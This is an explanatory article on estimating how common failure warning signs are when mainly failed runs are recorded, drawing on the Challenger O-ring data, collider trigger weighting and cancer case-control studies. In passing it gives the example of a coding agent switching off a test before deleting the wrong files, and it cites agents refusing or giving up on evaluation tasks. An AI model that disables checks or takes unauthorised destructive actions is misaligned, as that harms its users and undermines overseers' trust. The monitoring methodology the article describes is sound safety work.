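# Estimating precursor frequencies from selectively recorded model failures

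## Why failed runs alone cannot show how common a warning sign is

A warning sign, or precursor, is an event that sometimes comes before a failure, such as an odd vibration before an engine seizes or a coding agent switching off a test shortly before it deletes the wrong files. To judge how well a sign predicts failure, an investigator needs to know how often it appeared before failures and how often it appeared when nothing went wrong. Organisations usually keep better records of failures than of ordinary operation, so the second count is often missing. Medicine, engineering and physics have long had this problem, and AI developers now have it too, because their systems make far more runs than anyone can read and some developers keep complete records only of the runs that ended badly.

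### Twenty-three shuttle flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart during its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The night before, people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had held a three-hour teleconference about how the forecast temperature of 31°F would affect the O-rings.

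*Challenger*, a teaching note by Cherry from the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to a 1989 analysis by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. It includes a plot that, by their account, played an important role in the discussion before the launch. The plot shows the seven flights that came back with heat damage to the rings in the boosters' field joints, which crews close at the launch site. The coldest of these flights, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the other five had one each. The points form a rough U, and the participants concluded that the flight history held no evidence of a temperature effect.

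The seven flights with damage cannot show by themselves whether cold mattered. Four flew with joints below 65°F and three above, a nearly even split, but interpreting it requires knowing how many of all the flights were cold, including the undamaged ones. Montana State University's *Challenger Shuttle O-Ring Data* reproduces the full table of 23 flights from the 1989 article. The 16 undamaged flights all flew at 66°F or above, so all 4 cold flights had damage, compared with 3 of 19 warm ones. If cold had made no difference, the chance of all 4 cold flights being among the 7 damaged ones would have been about 0.4% (35 in 8,855). That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen by looking at the data.

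The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made the same criticism in 1986, that managers had compared the damaged flights with one another and left out the rest. It counted 20 flights at 66°F or above, one more than the 1989 table has, and 3 of the 20 were damaged. The extra flight must be STS-4, whose boosters sank at sea, so nobody inspected its rings. The commission therefore counted a missing record as a good outcome. That hardly matters here, but it could in an archive with thousands of missing records.

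From February 1984, technicians tested the field joints for leaks at 200 psi instead of 50 or 100, and the Commission linked the higher pressure to holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change, so the pressure might explain their damage. Checking this requires data on undamaged flights as well as damaged ones. Among the 15 flights tested at 200 psi, damage appears on 4 of 4 cold flights and 2 of 11 warm ones, so the higher pressure does not account for the difference between cold and warm flights.

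It is partly unfair to blame the engineers for drawing the wrong graph, as the usual account does. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers on the call, report that the engineers knew the ring temperatures of only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and much other data in September 1985 but received none of it. The engineers still recommended against launching below 53°F, and their managers reversed them. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about that written recommendation. The 2002 account is hard to reconcile with the seven-point plot in the 1989 article, but in both versions the discussion did not include the temperatures of the undamaged flights.

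### Terms, and why to fix them first

A *run* is one complete attempt by a system at a task, and is the unit of counting unless otherwise stated. A *failure* is the bad outcome of interest. A *warning sign* is an observable event in a run that may come before a failure and may also occur without one. A *full record* holds everything needed to check a run for the sign, so a one-line summary does not qualify. For AI agents, logs can contain prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). A *trigger* is the rule that decides which runs get a full record.

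In the shuttle case, a flight is a run, ring damage is the failure, and a cold joint is the warning sign. Damage was also, in effect, the trigger, because people chose which flights to look at based on damage.

Investigators should define what counts as a failure and what counts as a sign before counting, because small changes in these definitions change the numbers a lot. The Commission's table also lists damage in the boosters' nozzle joints. Counting that damage raises the number of failures from 7 of the 23 flights to 14, including 10 of the 19 warm flights. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Challenger USA Space Shuttle O-Ring* (1993) has two versions of the data, one for erosion or blow-by (hot gas getting past a ring) and one for erosion only. They differ only on the 75°F flight, which had blow-by but no field-joint erosion. The erosion-only version doesn't count that flight as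 a failure, which removes the right arm of the U.

Whether a run shows the warning sign also depends on how the sign is measured. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed findings that used air temperature instead of joint temperature, with distress on 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder launch. One of those four is almost certainly the flight with the coldest rings and the worst damage, because the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F.

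### The two-by-two table

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 1,000,000 times. A counter shows that 200 runs failed, and the developer kept full records of only those 200. Reviewers find the warning sign in 120 of them. In a four-cell table that sorts runs by warning sign and outcome, the developer can fill in only the two cells for failed runs, 120 with the sign and 80 without.

| | Failed | Did not fail |
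|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 120 | unknown |
| Sign absent | 80 | unknown |
| All runs | 200 | 999,800 |

The sign came before 60% of failures, but an operator wants to know how likely a run is to fail once it has shown the sign. Calculating that probability requires both counts in the top row, and the cell for runs that showed the sign but did not fail is empty.

Three inputs settle it. Write *s* for the share of failures that showed the sign (0.6 here), *f* for the failure rate (0.0002), and *q* for the background rate, meaning the share of non-failed runs that show the sign. Out of N runs, N × f × s fail with the sign and N × (1 − f) × q show it without failing. Dividing the failures with the sign by all runs with the sign makes N cancel and leaves Bayes' rule:

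risk given the sign = (s × f) / (s × f + q × (1 − f))

The 200 failure records are the same whatever q is, but the risk of failure in a run with the sign depends on q. If q is 1%, then 9,998 uneventful runs also showed the sign, and the risk is 120 out of 10,118, or about 1.2%. This is about sixty times the overall failure rate and probably worth an alert. If q is 30%, then 299,940 uneventful runs showed the sign, and the risk is 120 out of 300,060, or about 0.04%. An alert would then fire about 2,500 times for every failure it caught. If q is 60%, the risk equals the overall failure rate of 0.02%, and the sign doesn't help predict failure. If q is higher still, runs with the sign are safer than runs without it.

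In terms of odds, the rule is that the odds of failure given the sign equal the overall odds of failure multiplied by s/q. That ratio is 60 when q is 1% and 2 when q is 30%. Reading the failures more carefully improves the estimate of s, and a better counter improves the estimate of f, but neither improves the estimate of q.

The direct way to estimate q is to check for the sign in runs that did not have the failure. These *comparison runs* can be a small share of all runs, but they need to be a representative sample of the runs without the failure, or one whose bias is known.

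### Three kinds of selective recording

In a smaller example, 100 of 10,000 runs fail. The sign appears in 60 of the failures and in 990 of the 9,900 other runs, so q, its rate among runs that don't fail, is 10%. Of the 1,050 runs with the sign, 60 fail, or 5.7%. To save storage, the system keeps every run that trips a trigger and a random tenth of the rest, and an analyst computes rates directly from the kept records.

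The trigger might be the failure itself. It might be the sign, as when a monitor saves a transcript whenever it sees a suspicious command. Or it might be something linked to both, such as length. Say that 2,000 of the runs are long, and that they include 80 of the failures, 56 of those with the sign, while 672 of the 1,920 long runs that end well show the sign too. On average, the analyst finds this:

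| | All runs | Trigger: failure | Trigger: sign | Trigger: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures with the sign | 60% | 60% | 94% | 69% |
| Background rate q | 10% | 10% | 53% | 26% |
| Risk given the sign | 5.7% | 38% | 5.7% | 7.4% |

When a failure triggers recording, the analyst overstates the risk of failure after a warning sign more than sixfold, because the system keeps every failed run but discards nine in ten false alarms. The estimates of the sign's frequency among failures and its background rate, q, are still correct because the kept runs are a fair sample within each outcome. Without the random tenth of runs, the analyst cannot estimate q at all, and the naive risk rises to 100% because every run in the archive failed.

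Recording runs because they show the sign has the opposite effect. The estimated risk of failure given the sign is correct, but the sign looks common among good runs and nearly universal among bad ones. An analyst who used q from this archive in Bayes' rule would conclude that the sign is little help in predicting failure.

If run length determines which runs are recorded, none of the results in the table hold, and this kind of selection is also the easiest to introduce by accident. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs before the analysis. This is routine, and they note that whether to exclude such logs depends on the goals of the analysis. But if agents that show the warning sign also tend to hit their token limit or crash, and such runs also tend to fail, the filter selects on something linked to both the sign and failure. The same guide recommends sampling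 passes as well as fails, deliberately oversampling rare categories, and reviewing runs that an automated scanner did not flag. These steps help to recover q, provided that analysts record how much they oversampled each group.

### Weights

The correction is simple when the recording probability, the chance that a given run ends up with a full record, is known. Count each kept run not once but 1/π times, where π is its recording probability. This number is the run's *weight*, and it says how many original runs the kept one stands for. (Survey statisticians call it the design weight, as in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*.) The estimator goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*:

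estimated number of runs with a property = sum of 1/π over the kept runs that have it

Weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of being kept works because a run with a one-in-ten chance adds 10 to the sum one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. In the archive that records on failure, the 60 failures with the sign have weight 1 and the 99 uneventful records with the sign have weight 10, for a total of 60 + 990 = 1,050 runs with the sign. The estimated risk falls from 38% back to 60 out of 1,050, or 5.7%. The same weighting corrects the archives that record on the sign or on length. To estimate a rate such as q, the analyst divides one weighted count by another. The ratio of two unbiased counts is not exactly unbiased, but the bias is negligible in large samples.

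de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, state the conditions: the probabilities must be known, and none may be zero. A run that the trigger could never have kept has no weight, and no kept run can stand in for it. This is the position of the developer with 200 failures and nothing else, who has to bring in q from outside or assume a range for it. When the probabilities exist but nobody knows them, estimates are likely to carry selection bias, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove it. Where several triggers can each save the same run, as at particle colliders, π has to combine them all.

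Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If a system keeps one uneventful run in 1,000, each such record with the sign adds 1,000 to the count, so one record more or fewer can change the conclusion. The uncertainty depends on how many records someone read, not on how many runs those records represent.

AI researchers also use weights in the opposite direction, to estimate f when failures are too rare to wait for. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) deals with failures that might occur once in a billion attempts. Its method alters a model's parameters to make failures more frequent, samples from the altered model, and reweights the samples to estimate the original model's failure probability. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards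 partial outputs that seem more likely to lead to the rare event. Either approach could supply a better f, but the background rate still has to come from runs that ended well.

### How sure a rate is

A rate estimated from a sample needs an interval. For a simple random sample of n records with an observed rate p, the usual 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is adequate when the sign is present in at least a few dozen records and absent from at least a few dozen. Suppose the developer with a million runs checks 300 randomly chosen runs that ended well and finds the sign in 30. Then q is 10%, give or take 3.4 points, and the risk given the sign is between about 0.09% and 0.18%. Checking those runs might take an afternoon, and the result rules out both the 1.2% and the 0.04% from the earlier example.

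The formula fails when the reviewers find no records with the sign, because it then gives an interval of zero width. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a remedy, the *rule of three*, for surgeons reporting operations with no complications. If the true rate is q, the chance that n independent records all lack the sign is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, for n above 30.

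So 300 comparison runs without the sign put q below 1%. At that upper limit, the risk that a run with the sign fails is the 1.2% worked out earlier, but if q were 0, every such run would fail. The 300 runs are therefore compatible with any risk from 1.2% to near certainty. To show that the risk is at least one in two, the developer would need to lower the limit on q to 0.012%, which takes about 25,000 comparison runs without the sign. The limit must be this low because failures are rare. Across a million good runs, even a tiny q can produce far more runs with the sign than the 120 bad ones.

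None of the 16 undamaged shuttle flights was cold. Sixteen flights are too few for the shortcut, so the exact upper limit on q is needed, which is 17%. Damage on all 4 cold flights is compatible with a true damage rate as low as 47%. The Commission wrote that damage was almost a certainty below 65°F. Four flights are too few to establish that, but a 47% damage rate would still have been reason enough to wait for warmer weather.

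An upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds adopted out of caution can backfire there. In Bayes' rule, for example, the highest q gives the lowest risk given the sign, so an analyst who uses the upper limit to be safe makes the sign look less dangerous than it may be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism also accumulates when several bounds go into one calculation. It is better to carry the whole range of q through the calculation and report the resulting range.

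### Runs, steps and time windows

The same events give different rates depending on what is counted. Ring damage affected 7 of 23 shuttle flights, or 30%, but only 10 of 138 field-joint rings, or 7%. Both rates are correct, but they are not interchangeable in the formula.

Reports on AI agents mix units in the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said in some form that the task was unsolvable. The first percentage is a share of attempts and the second is a share of messages, and an agent that repeats itself can produce many such messages in one attempt. The two percentages therefore do not show that giving up was three times as common as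 refusing.

Differences in run length distort the comparison most. Suppose the sign appears at random in one step out of every 200, regardless of whether the run fails. A 10-step run then has about a 5% chance of showing it, and a 400-step run about 86%. If failing runs tend to be long because the agent keeps trying, the sign will appear in most failures and few successes, so counting the runs that contain it will make it look like a strong predictor. Counting how often it appears per step would show the same rate in both groups. The count by run is accurate, but much of the difference it shows comes from length, which an operator could have measured directly.

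Time windows raise a similar difficulty. Investigators often look at the last few minutes before a failure, but a successful run has no failure to count back from. Suppose a sign occurs at random about once an hour, so that it appears in roughly 15% of ten-minute windows and 95% of three-hour runs. If 40% of failures had the sign in their final ten minutes, comparing them with other ten-minute windows would link the sign to failure, while comparing them with whole runs would misleadingly link it to success. The comparison records must cover the same length of time as the failure records, and preferably a similar stage of the task.

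## Events selected by a trigger in particle colliders

Particle physicists have corrected for selective recording for decades, because colliders produce far more data than anyone can store. Until June 2026, bunches of protons crossed 40 million times a second inside detectors such as ATLAS and CMS at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). A full ATLAS record of one crossing takes about 1.5 megabytes, so storing every crossing would have required writing about 60 terabytes a second. Most of that data would have shown familiar low-energy collisions, while some of the processes physicists look for occur once in many millions of crossings. The experiments therefore choose in real time which crossings to keep and permanently discard the rest.

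Physicists call one crossing an *event*, and at a collider the unit of counting is the event instead of the run. (In physics, a "run" is a period of data-taking.) CERN, which operates the LHC, switched it off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030, so the latest rates are from the 2022–2026 operating period.

### How a trigger selects events

*The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) describes two stages of selection. The first, Level 1, uses custom electronics to take coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors. It passes on about 100,000 events a second. The second, the high-level trigger, is software running on about 60,000 processor cores. It uses the detector's full detail, typically takes 300 milliseconds per event, and sends about 3,000 events a second to the main store. Overall, the two stages keep about one event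 in 10,000.

CMS works in much the same way. According to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026), its Level 1 trigger takes about 4 microseconds to make each decision. Gaps between the bunches lower the average crossing rate to about 30 million a second. Up to 110,000 of these crossings pass Level 1 each second, and a few thousand reach storage.

A collider trigger is a menu of rules, such as "at least one muon above a given momentum", and an event that passes any of them can be stored. Most of the rules select on energy or momentum, which are linked to nearly everything physicists measure. Rates computed directly from the stored events are therefore wrong in the same way as those from the archive of long runs in the earlier example. To recover the original numbers, physicists need to know how likely each stored event was to be recorded.

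### Prescales

Some rules accept more events than the experiment can store. The experiment then keeps a random one in *d* of the accepted events, and *d* is called the *prescale*. At ATLAS a random generator makes the choice for each event, according to ATLAS's *Prescales and Prescale Sets*. Each kept event has a recording probability of 1/d and so a weight of d. Lendermann, Haller and colleagues (2009), in *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis*, give the error on the weighted total:

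error = √(sum of the squared weights)

If a trigger with a prescale of 100 keeps 40 events, the estimated total is 4,000, with an error of √(40 × 100²), or about 630. That is 16% of the total, the same relative error as on a plain count of 40. Without the prescale, the experiment would have stored about 4,000 events, and the error would have been about 63.

The formula gives the error on the underlying rate. This error is not zero even when d is 1, because the number of events in any period varies by chance. An analyst who only wants to know how many events occurred in that one period can replace each squared weight w² with w(w − 1). With a prescale of 100, this only reduces the error from 632 to 629, but with no prescale the error falls to zero, as it should.

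Operators change prescales during data-taking as the beam weakens. The weights are still known because ATLAS stores every trigger configuration it has used and logs the prescales applied to each short block of data, as *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes. However, large changes in the prescale make the estimated total noisy. Suppose 10,000 events of interest occur in each of two periods, with prescales of 2 and 100. The experiment keeps 5,000 events from the first and 100 from the second. Weighting each event by its own prescale gives 20,000 with an error of about 1,010, nearly all of it from the 100 heavily weighted events.

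Lendermann and colleagues recommend averaging the weights over the periods. All 5,100 events then get the same weight, 20,000/5,100 or 3.92, and the error falls to 280. For a given total, equal weights always give the smallest error. This method assumes that the events were equally common in both periods. If 20,000 had occurred in the second period, the true total would be 30,000. Separate weights would still give about 30,000, but the averaged weight would give about 20,400, because it relies almost entirely on the first period.

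### Several triggers that can save the same event

Suppose 10,000 events each satisfy two triggers, A with a prescale of 10 and B with a prescale of 20. A records about 1,000 of them and B about 500. Weighting each recorded event by its trigger's prescale gives a total of about 10,000 for each trigger, so an analyst who pools the two samples and adds up the weights gets about 20,000, twice the true number.

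The correct weight comes from the chance that at least one trigger records the event. A fails to record it with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.95. If the two random choices are independent, both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the event is in the archive with probability 0.145 and its weight is 6.9. For any number of triggers,

P = 1 − (1 − r₁/d₁)(1 − r₂/d₂)(1 − r₃/d₃)…

where r is 1 for each rule that the event satisfied and 0 for each rule that it did not. An event that satisfied only B has a weight of 20.

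The weight depends on which rules the event satisfied, including any whose prescale then rejected it, rather than on which trigger saved it. The archive therefore has to hold each rule's result from before the prescale. ATLAS stores these results at Level 1 but not for the high-level trigger, where it applies the prescale first to save computing time and never evaluates the rule on events that the prescale drops. Analysts who need the missing results have to run the selection again.

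Lendermann and colleagues call using this formula the Inclusion Method and compare it with two simpler methods. In the Division Method, the analyst divides the events into ranges of a measured quantity, such as energy, and uses only one trigger in each range. In the Exclusion Method, the analyst finds the trigger with the smallest prescale among those an event satisfied, uses the event only if that trigger recorded it, and weights it by that prescale. All three methods give correct totals, but they discard different amounts of data. In the example, the Exclusion Method uses only the 1,000 events that A recorded, with an error of about 316. The Inclusion Method uses all 1,450 recorded events, with an error of about 263.

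For two triggers, the error can shrink by at most a factor of √2, which happens when both prescales are large and equal. Lendermann and colleagues expect the gain to be rather small in many practical cases, so using the simpler method usually sacrifices little precision.

Wrongly assuming independence causes a much larger error. ATLAS often links prescales on purpose. In its example, one trigger keeps 1 in 18 events and another keeps 1 in 16. The high-level trigger would have to process 11% of the events if the choices were independent, but only about 6% if the smaller sample is a subset of the larger. In the subset case, the correct weight for an event that satisfied both triggers is 16. The independence formula would give 8.7, making the count 45% too low.

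### Reference triggers

A prescale discards events at random, but triggers also lose events because their measurements are rough. The *efficiency* of a rule, ε, is the share of events of interest that it accepts before any prescale. The weight of each event the rule records becomes d/ε.

Physicists measure a rule's efficiency on events that a separate *reference trigger* recorded using different information, because the rule accepted every event that it recorded itself. To test a calorimeter rule, they might take events from a muon trigger. If 2,000 of these are events of interest and the calorimeter rule accepted 1,700 of them, its efficiency is 85%. With a prescale of 10, each event that the rule kept then counts as 10/0.85, or about 11.8, events.

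The estimate is biased when the reference trigger tends to record events that the rule is more likely to accept. This can happen when the two triggers share a component. If that component fails in 10% of events, the reference sample contains none of those events, so the estimate misses the loss. The bias can also come from the events themselves. Collisions that produce many particle tracks tend to deposit more energy, so a reference trigger that counts tracks will tend to record events that a calorimeter rule accepts. Physicists can then measure the efficiency separately at each energy. This removes the bias if, among events of the same energy, the number of tracks does not affect whether the calorimeter rule accepts them. It does not correct for a shared component that fails at random.

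Lendermann and colleagues also show that knowing a trigger's efficiency can reduce the error even when another trigger already covers every event. Suppose one trigger accepts all 10,000 events but has a prescale of 10, while another accepts only half the events and keeps them all. If the analyst uses only the prescales, 5,000 events get a weight of 1 and 500 get a weight of 10, and the error in the estimated total is 235 events. If the analyst also uses the 50% efficiency, all 5,500 events get a weight of 1.82 and the error falls to 135.

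That smaller error is valid only if the assumed efficiency is right. If the true efficiency were 45%, the second calculation would give about 9,180, which is too low by six times its stated error. The first calculation would still be correct because it doesn't use the efficiency.

### Turn-on curves

Efficiency usually varies from event to event. A trigger makes a quick estimate *x* of a quantity such as energy and accepts the event if *x* is above a threshold. Later analysis produces a better estimate, *y*. The probability of recording an event jumps from 0 to 1 when *x* crosses the threshold, but it rises gradually with *y* because events with the same *y* have a range of *x* values. Physicists call this gradual rise the *turn-on curve*.

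Pollmann (2019), in *Estimating the efficiency turn-on curve for a constant-threshold trigger*, works through an example with a threshold at x = 100. On average y is 0.2 times x, with normally distributed scatter (standard deviation 3), so the recording probability is 50% at y = 20. It is about 2% at y = 14, 16% at 17, 84% at 23 and 98% at 26. An event at y = 14 therefore has a weight of 44, and a few such events can dominate a total. Analysts can avoid this by using a trigger only where its efficiency exceeds some minimum, such as 10%.

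It also matters which point on the curve counts as "the threshold". ATLAS used to label its triggers by where the curve levels off and now uses the point of 50% efficiency. As a result, its 14 GeV muon trigger performs the same as the one it previously called 20 GeV, as *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024) notes. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is a unit of energy.)

Physicists normally measure the turn-on curve with calibration data, such as events from a reference trigger. Pollmann's method needs only the recorded events, with both x and y for each:

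1. Sort the events into a grid by x and y. At each x above the threshold, divide the counts by the total for that x, so that every value of x contributes equally.
2. At each y, add up the contributions from all values of x. Well above the threshold the sum is the same at every y. Lower down it falls, because some of the x values that would have contributed lie below the threshold and the trigger discarded those events.
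3. Fit a horizontal line to the flat part, or plateau.
4. Divide the sums by the height of the plateau. The result is the estimated turn-on curve.

The method infers what is missing below the threshold from the pattern above it. The trigger must depend only on x, accepting everything above the threshold and nothing below it, and the data must reach well into the plateau. The scatter of y around x must have the same general shape at every x, and the average of y and the width of the scatter must change no faster than linearly with x. When Pollmann gave either of them a quadratic term, no plateau appeared, so this failure is visible in the plot. Whether the shape is constant is harder to check without calibration data. Pollmann suggests checking the method against a calibration once, then using it to track changes over time.

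These conditions do not cover how common each value of x is. The first step weights every x equally, so the resulting curve describes events spread evenly over x. Higher energies are usually rarer, so more of the events at a given y come from below the threshold than if they were spread evenly. In Pollmann's example, if the number of events halved with every 35 units of x, the true recording probability at y = 20 would be about 38% instead of 50%. An analyst who used 50% would give those events too little weight.

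### Estimating what both of two triggers missed

LHCb, another detector at the LHC, studies particles that contain b quarks, such as B mesons. Its physicists can estimate a trigger's efficiency without a separate reference sample, because an event can often fire the trigger in more than one way.

LHCb's *Calculating trigger efficiencies* sets out the TISTOS method. For each B meson found in the stored data, software compares the detector hits used in the trigger's decision with the meson's hits. If the meson's decay products alone would have fired the trigger, the event is TOS, for "triggered on signal". If something else in the event would have fired it, the event is TIS, for "triggered independently of signal". Many events are both, which gives the method its name.

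Nobody knows what share of all events is TIS, because the trigger discarded the rest. Analysts do know what share of the TOS events is also TIS. If being TOS makes no difference to an event's chance of being TIS, the two shares are equal:

N(TIS) / N(total) = N(both) / N(TOS)

and therefore

N(total) = N(TIS) × N(TOS) / N(both)

Ecologists count fish in a lake with the same formula, under the name *capture-recapture*. Suppose they catch 200 fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch 150 fish, of which 30 have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so the 200 marked fish should be about a fifth of the lake's population, which gives 200 × 150/30 = 1,000. The two catches contained 320 different fish, so 680 escaped both times. The 680 also follows directly from the catches: 170 fish appeared only in the first, 120 only in the second and 30 in both, and 170 × 120/30 =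 680. In TISTOS, the two ways of firing the trigger take the place of the two catches, and the same calculation estimates how many events fired it in neither way. (It leaves out the few events, about 0.5% for b decays, that fire the trigger only through the signal and the rest of the event combined.)

In practice, TIS and TOS are not quite independent. Collisions produce b quarks in pairs, so when one B meson has high momentum its partner often does too, and an event that is easy to detect in one way is easy to detect in the other. The following invented numbers show the effect for 10,000 events, half with slow mesons and half with fast ones. Within each half, TIS and TOS are independent.

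| | Slow | Fast | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| TOS | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| TIS | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Both | 150 | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| Estimated total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,692 |

The trigger fired on 6,550 events, so its true efficiency is 65.5%. The pooled numbers give 85%, because the overlap is larger than it would be if the two were independent. Estimating the totals for slow and fast mesons separately and adding them gives the right answer. LHCb's analysts do the same with narrow ranges, or bins, of momentum. Binning removes only the correlation that comes from the binned quantities. Very narrow bins also contain few events in the overlap, which makes the estimate noisy.

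In *TriggerCalib*, Albrecht, Gooding and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a software package and tested it on simulated B meson decays with artificial background added. They divided the events by momentum and removed the background in three ways. The estimated efficiency of the first trigger stage was between 97.31% and 97.33% in every case, with statistical errors of 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. One way of removing the background assumes that the meson's measured mass is unrelated to its momentum. Statistical tests clearly rejected this assumption for the simulated mesons, but the resulting estimate still agreed with the other two, perhaps because the bias affected all the categories equally.

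The close agreement shows that the choice of background removal makes little difference for these decays, but Albrecht and colleagues do not compare the 97.3% with the simulation's true value. For evidence of accuracy they cite *Data driven trigger efficiency determination at LHCb* (Tolk, Albrecht and colleagues, 2014), where the estimate approached the true simulated value as the bins became finer. A trigger that catches 97% of events is also an easy case, because even if the estimated number of missed events were wrong by a third, the efficiency would change by only about one percentage point.

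### Events with no chance of being recorded

All of these corrections fail for events that no trigger could have recorded, because an event with a recording probability of zero has no weight. When Lendermann and colleagues correct for prescales alone, they require every event in the original sample to satisfy at least one of the chosen rules.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 events have too little energy to satisfy any rule on the trigger menu. The weighted total will then be about 8,000, a fifth too low, and the archive will contain no sign of the error. Capture-recapture does not help either, because the missing events do not appear in any trigger's sample. Physicists can limit their conclusions to the energies that the triggers cover, or they can estimate the rest with a simulation, but that estimate depends on the simulation being right.

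Events can also be lost because the selection software crashes or runs out of time. These losses are unlikely to be random, since crowded events take longer to process. ATLAS sends the affected events to a separate "debug stream" and runs the trigger on them again later. The stream received 411,878 events in 2015 and 1,507 in 2018, and the second attempt recovered between 96.5% and 99.5% of them each year. AI developers who drop crashed or incomplete runs before an analysis could instead set them aside and process them again.

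### Samples that do not depend on the trigger's rules

The most reliable way to avoid zero probabilities is to record some events at random. A *zero-bias* sample is drawn at random from crossings of filled bunches, whatever happens in them. One ATLAS version records about 10 events a second, each exactly one turn of the beam (about 89 microseconds) after a Level 1 trigger fires. The same bunches meet again, but what the detector records is unrelated to what fired the trigger.

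Random samples contain very few rare events. In a sample recorded at 10 events a second, a process that occurs once in a million crossings would appear about once every 28 hours. LHCb also records a sample without requiring any particular trigger, but it is too small for measuring trigger efficiencies.

A *minimum-bias* trigger requires a slight sign of a collision, such as a few hits in a scintillator, so that it does not record empty crossings. Even this requirement affects which collisions are recorded. *Minimum Bias Triggers at ATLAS, LHC* (2008) compared two rules in simulation, one that required hits in coincidence and one based on the total number of hits. The second rule would accept about 30% more of the diffractive events, in which protons glance off each other and most particles fly forward. It would also accept 15% of the events in which the beam hits stray gas.

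ATLAS combines random recording with oversampling in its *enhanced bias* data. For about an hour, it adds a special menu that records 300 events a second, or about a million events. The menu includes Level 1 rules for high, medium and low momentum, plus a random trigger for the most common events. It applies no high-level selection, and each event has a single known weight. The weighted sample gives the same results as a zero-bias sample would, but contains many more of the rare, energetic events.

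ATLAS uses the sample to predict how often each trigger will fire, so the weights can be tested directly against recorded rates. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* compares predicted and recorded rates for 957 triggers. Most of the differences were about as large as chance would produce. In a similar comparison that ATLAS presented in 2016, the differences divided by their statistical errors had a mean of −0.06 and a spread of 1.07, where chance alone would give 0 and 1. A few predictions were too low, partly because of which Level 1 rules the special menu included and partly because the beam's intensity changed during the hour.

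This is good evidence that weighting works when the recording probabilities are known. However, the average statistical error on a single trigger's predicted rate was 10%, so the comparison could not detect small errors in individual triggers. It also tested only how often the triggers fire, and a trigger's rate can be predicted accurately even if the trigger misses half of the events it was designed to catch.

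### Smaller records of more events

Experiments can also keep less information about each event. In 2022 ATLAS saved records of 4.5 kilobytes, about 1/300 the size of a full record, at up to 6,000 a second. That is twice the rate of the main store, for about 0.6% of its data volume. CMS calls its version *data scouting* and stores between 2,000 and 20,000 events a second, depending on the data format, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026). For many events, LHCb saves only the particle candidates relevant to the trigger's decision, as Gooding describes.

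The savings come from discarding the raw detector readings. According to *Probing light axion-like particles in vector boson fusion at CMS* (2026), a scouting record contains tracks, energy clusters, muons and other particle candidates that the trigger software has already reconstructed. Physicists can count these in far more events, but they cannot check the reconstruction against the individual hits or look for a feature that nobody thought to save. When they need the complete record, CMS can instead "park" events, storing them in full and postponing the processing, which saves computing time but not storage space.

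Scouting has so far covered only events that passed Level 1, so events that Level 1 rejects still have no chance of being recorded. CMS is developing a system that would send selected Level 1 measurements from all 40 million crossings a second to a dedicated group of processors, according to *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS* (2026). For studies that need only these coarse measurements, physicists would no longer depend on which events Level 1 accepts.

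## Early symptoms of cancer in patients and in people who stayed well

Unlike collider physicists, medical researchers who study past patients can rarely work out how likely each record was to reach the archive. They also have to read each person's notes, which is slow. They usually use a *case-control study*, in which they collect all or most of the people who had the bad outcome (*cases*) and separately draw a sample of people who did not (*controls*). Cases correspond to failed runs and controls to comparison runs.

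The design suits research on cancer symptoms because the symptoms are common and the cancers are rare. A British general practitioner (GP) sees about one patient a year with a new colorectal cancer, but on most working days hears about symptoms that could be caused by some kind of cancer. A study that follows people and waits for cancers to appear needs a very large sample. Rasmussen, Haastrup and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive values of colorectal cancer alarm symptoms in the general population*, surveyed 37,455 Danes aged 40 or over, and only 64 were diagnosed with colorectal cancer within a year.

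### Rectal bleeding in Exeter

In *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis*, Hamilton, Round and colleagues (2005) searched all 21 general practices in Exeter, England, for every patient aged 40 or over diagnosed with colorectal cancer between 1998 and 2002. They matched each patient with five people of the same sex, practice and approximate age who were alive on the date of the diagnosis and had never had the disease. After exclusions, they had 349 cases and 1,744 controls.

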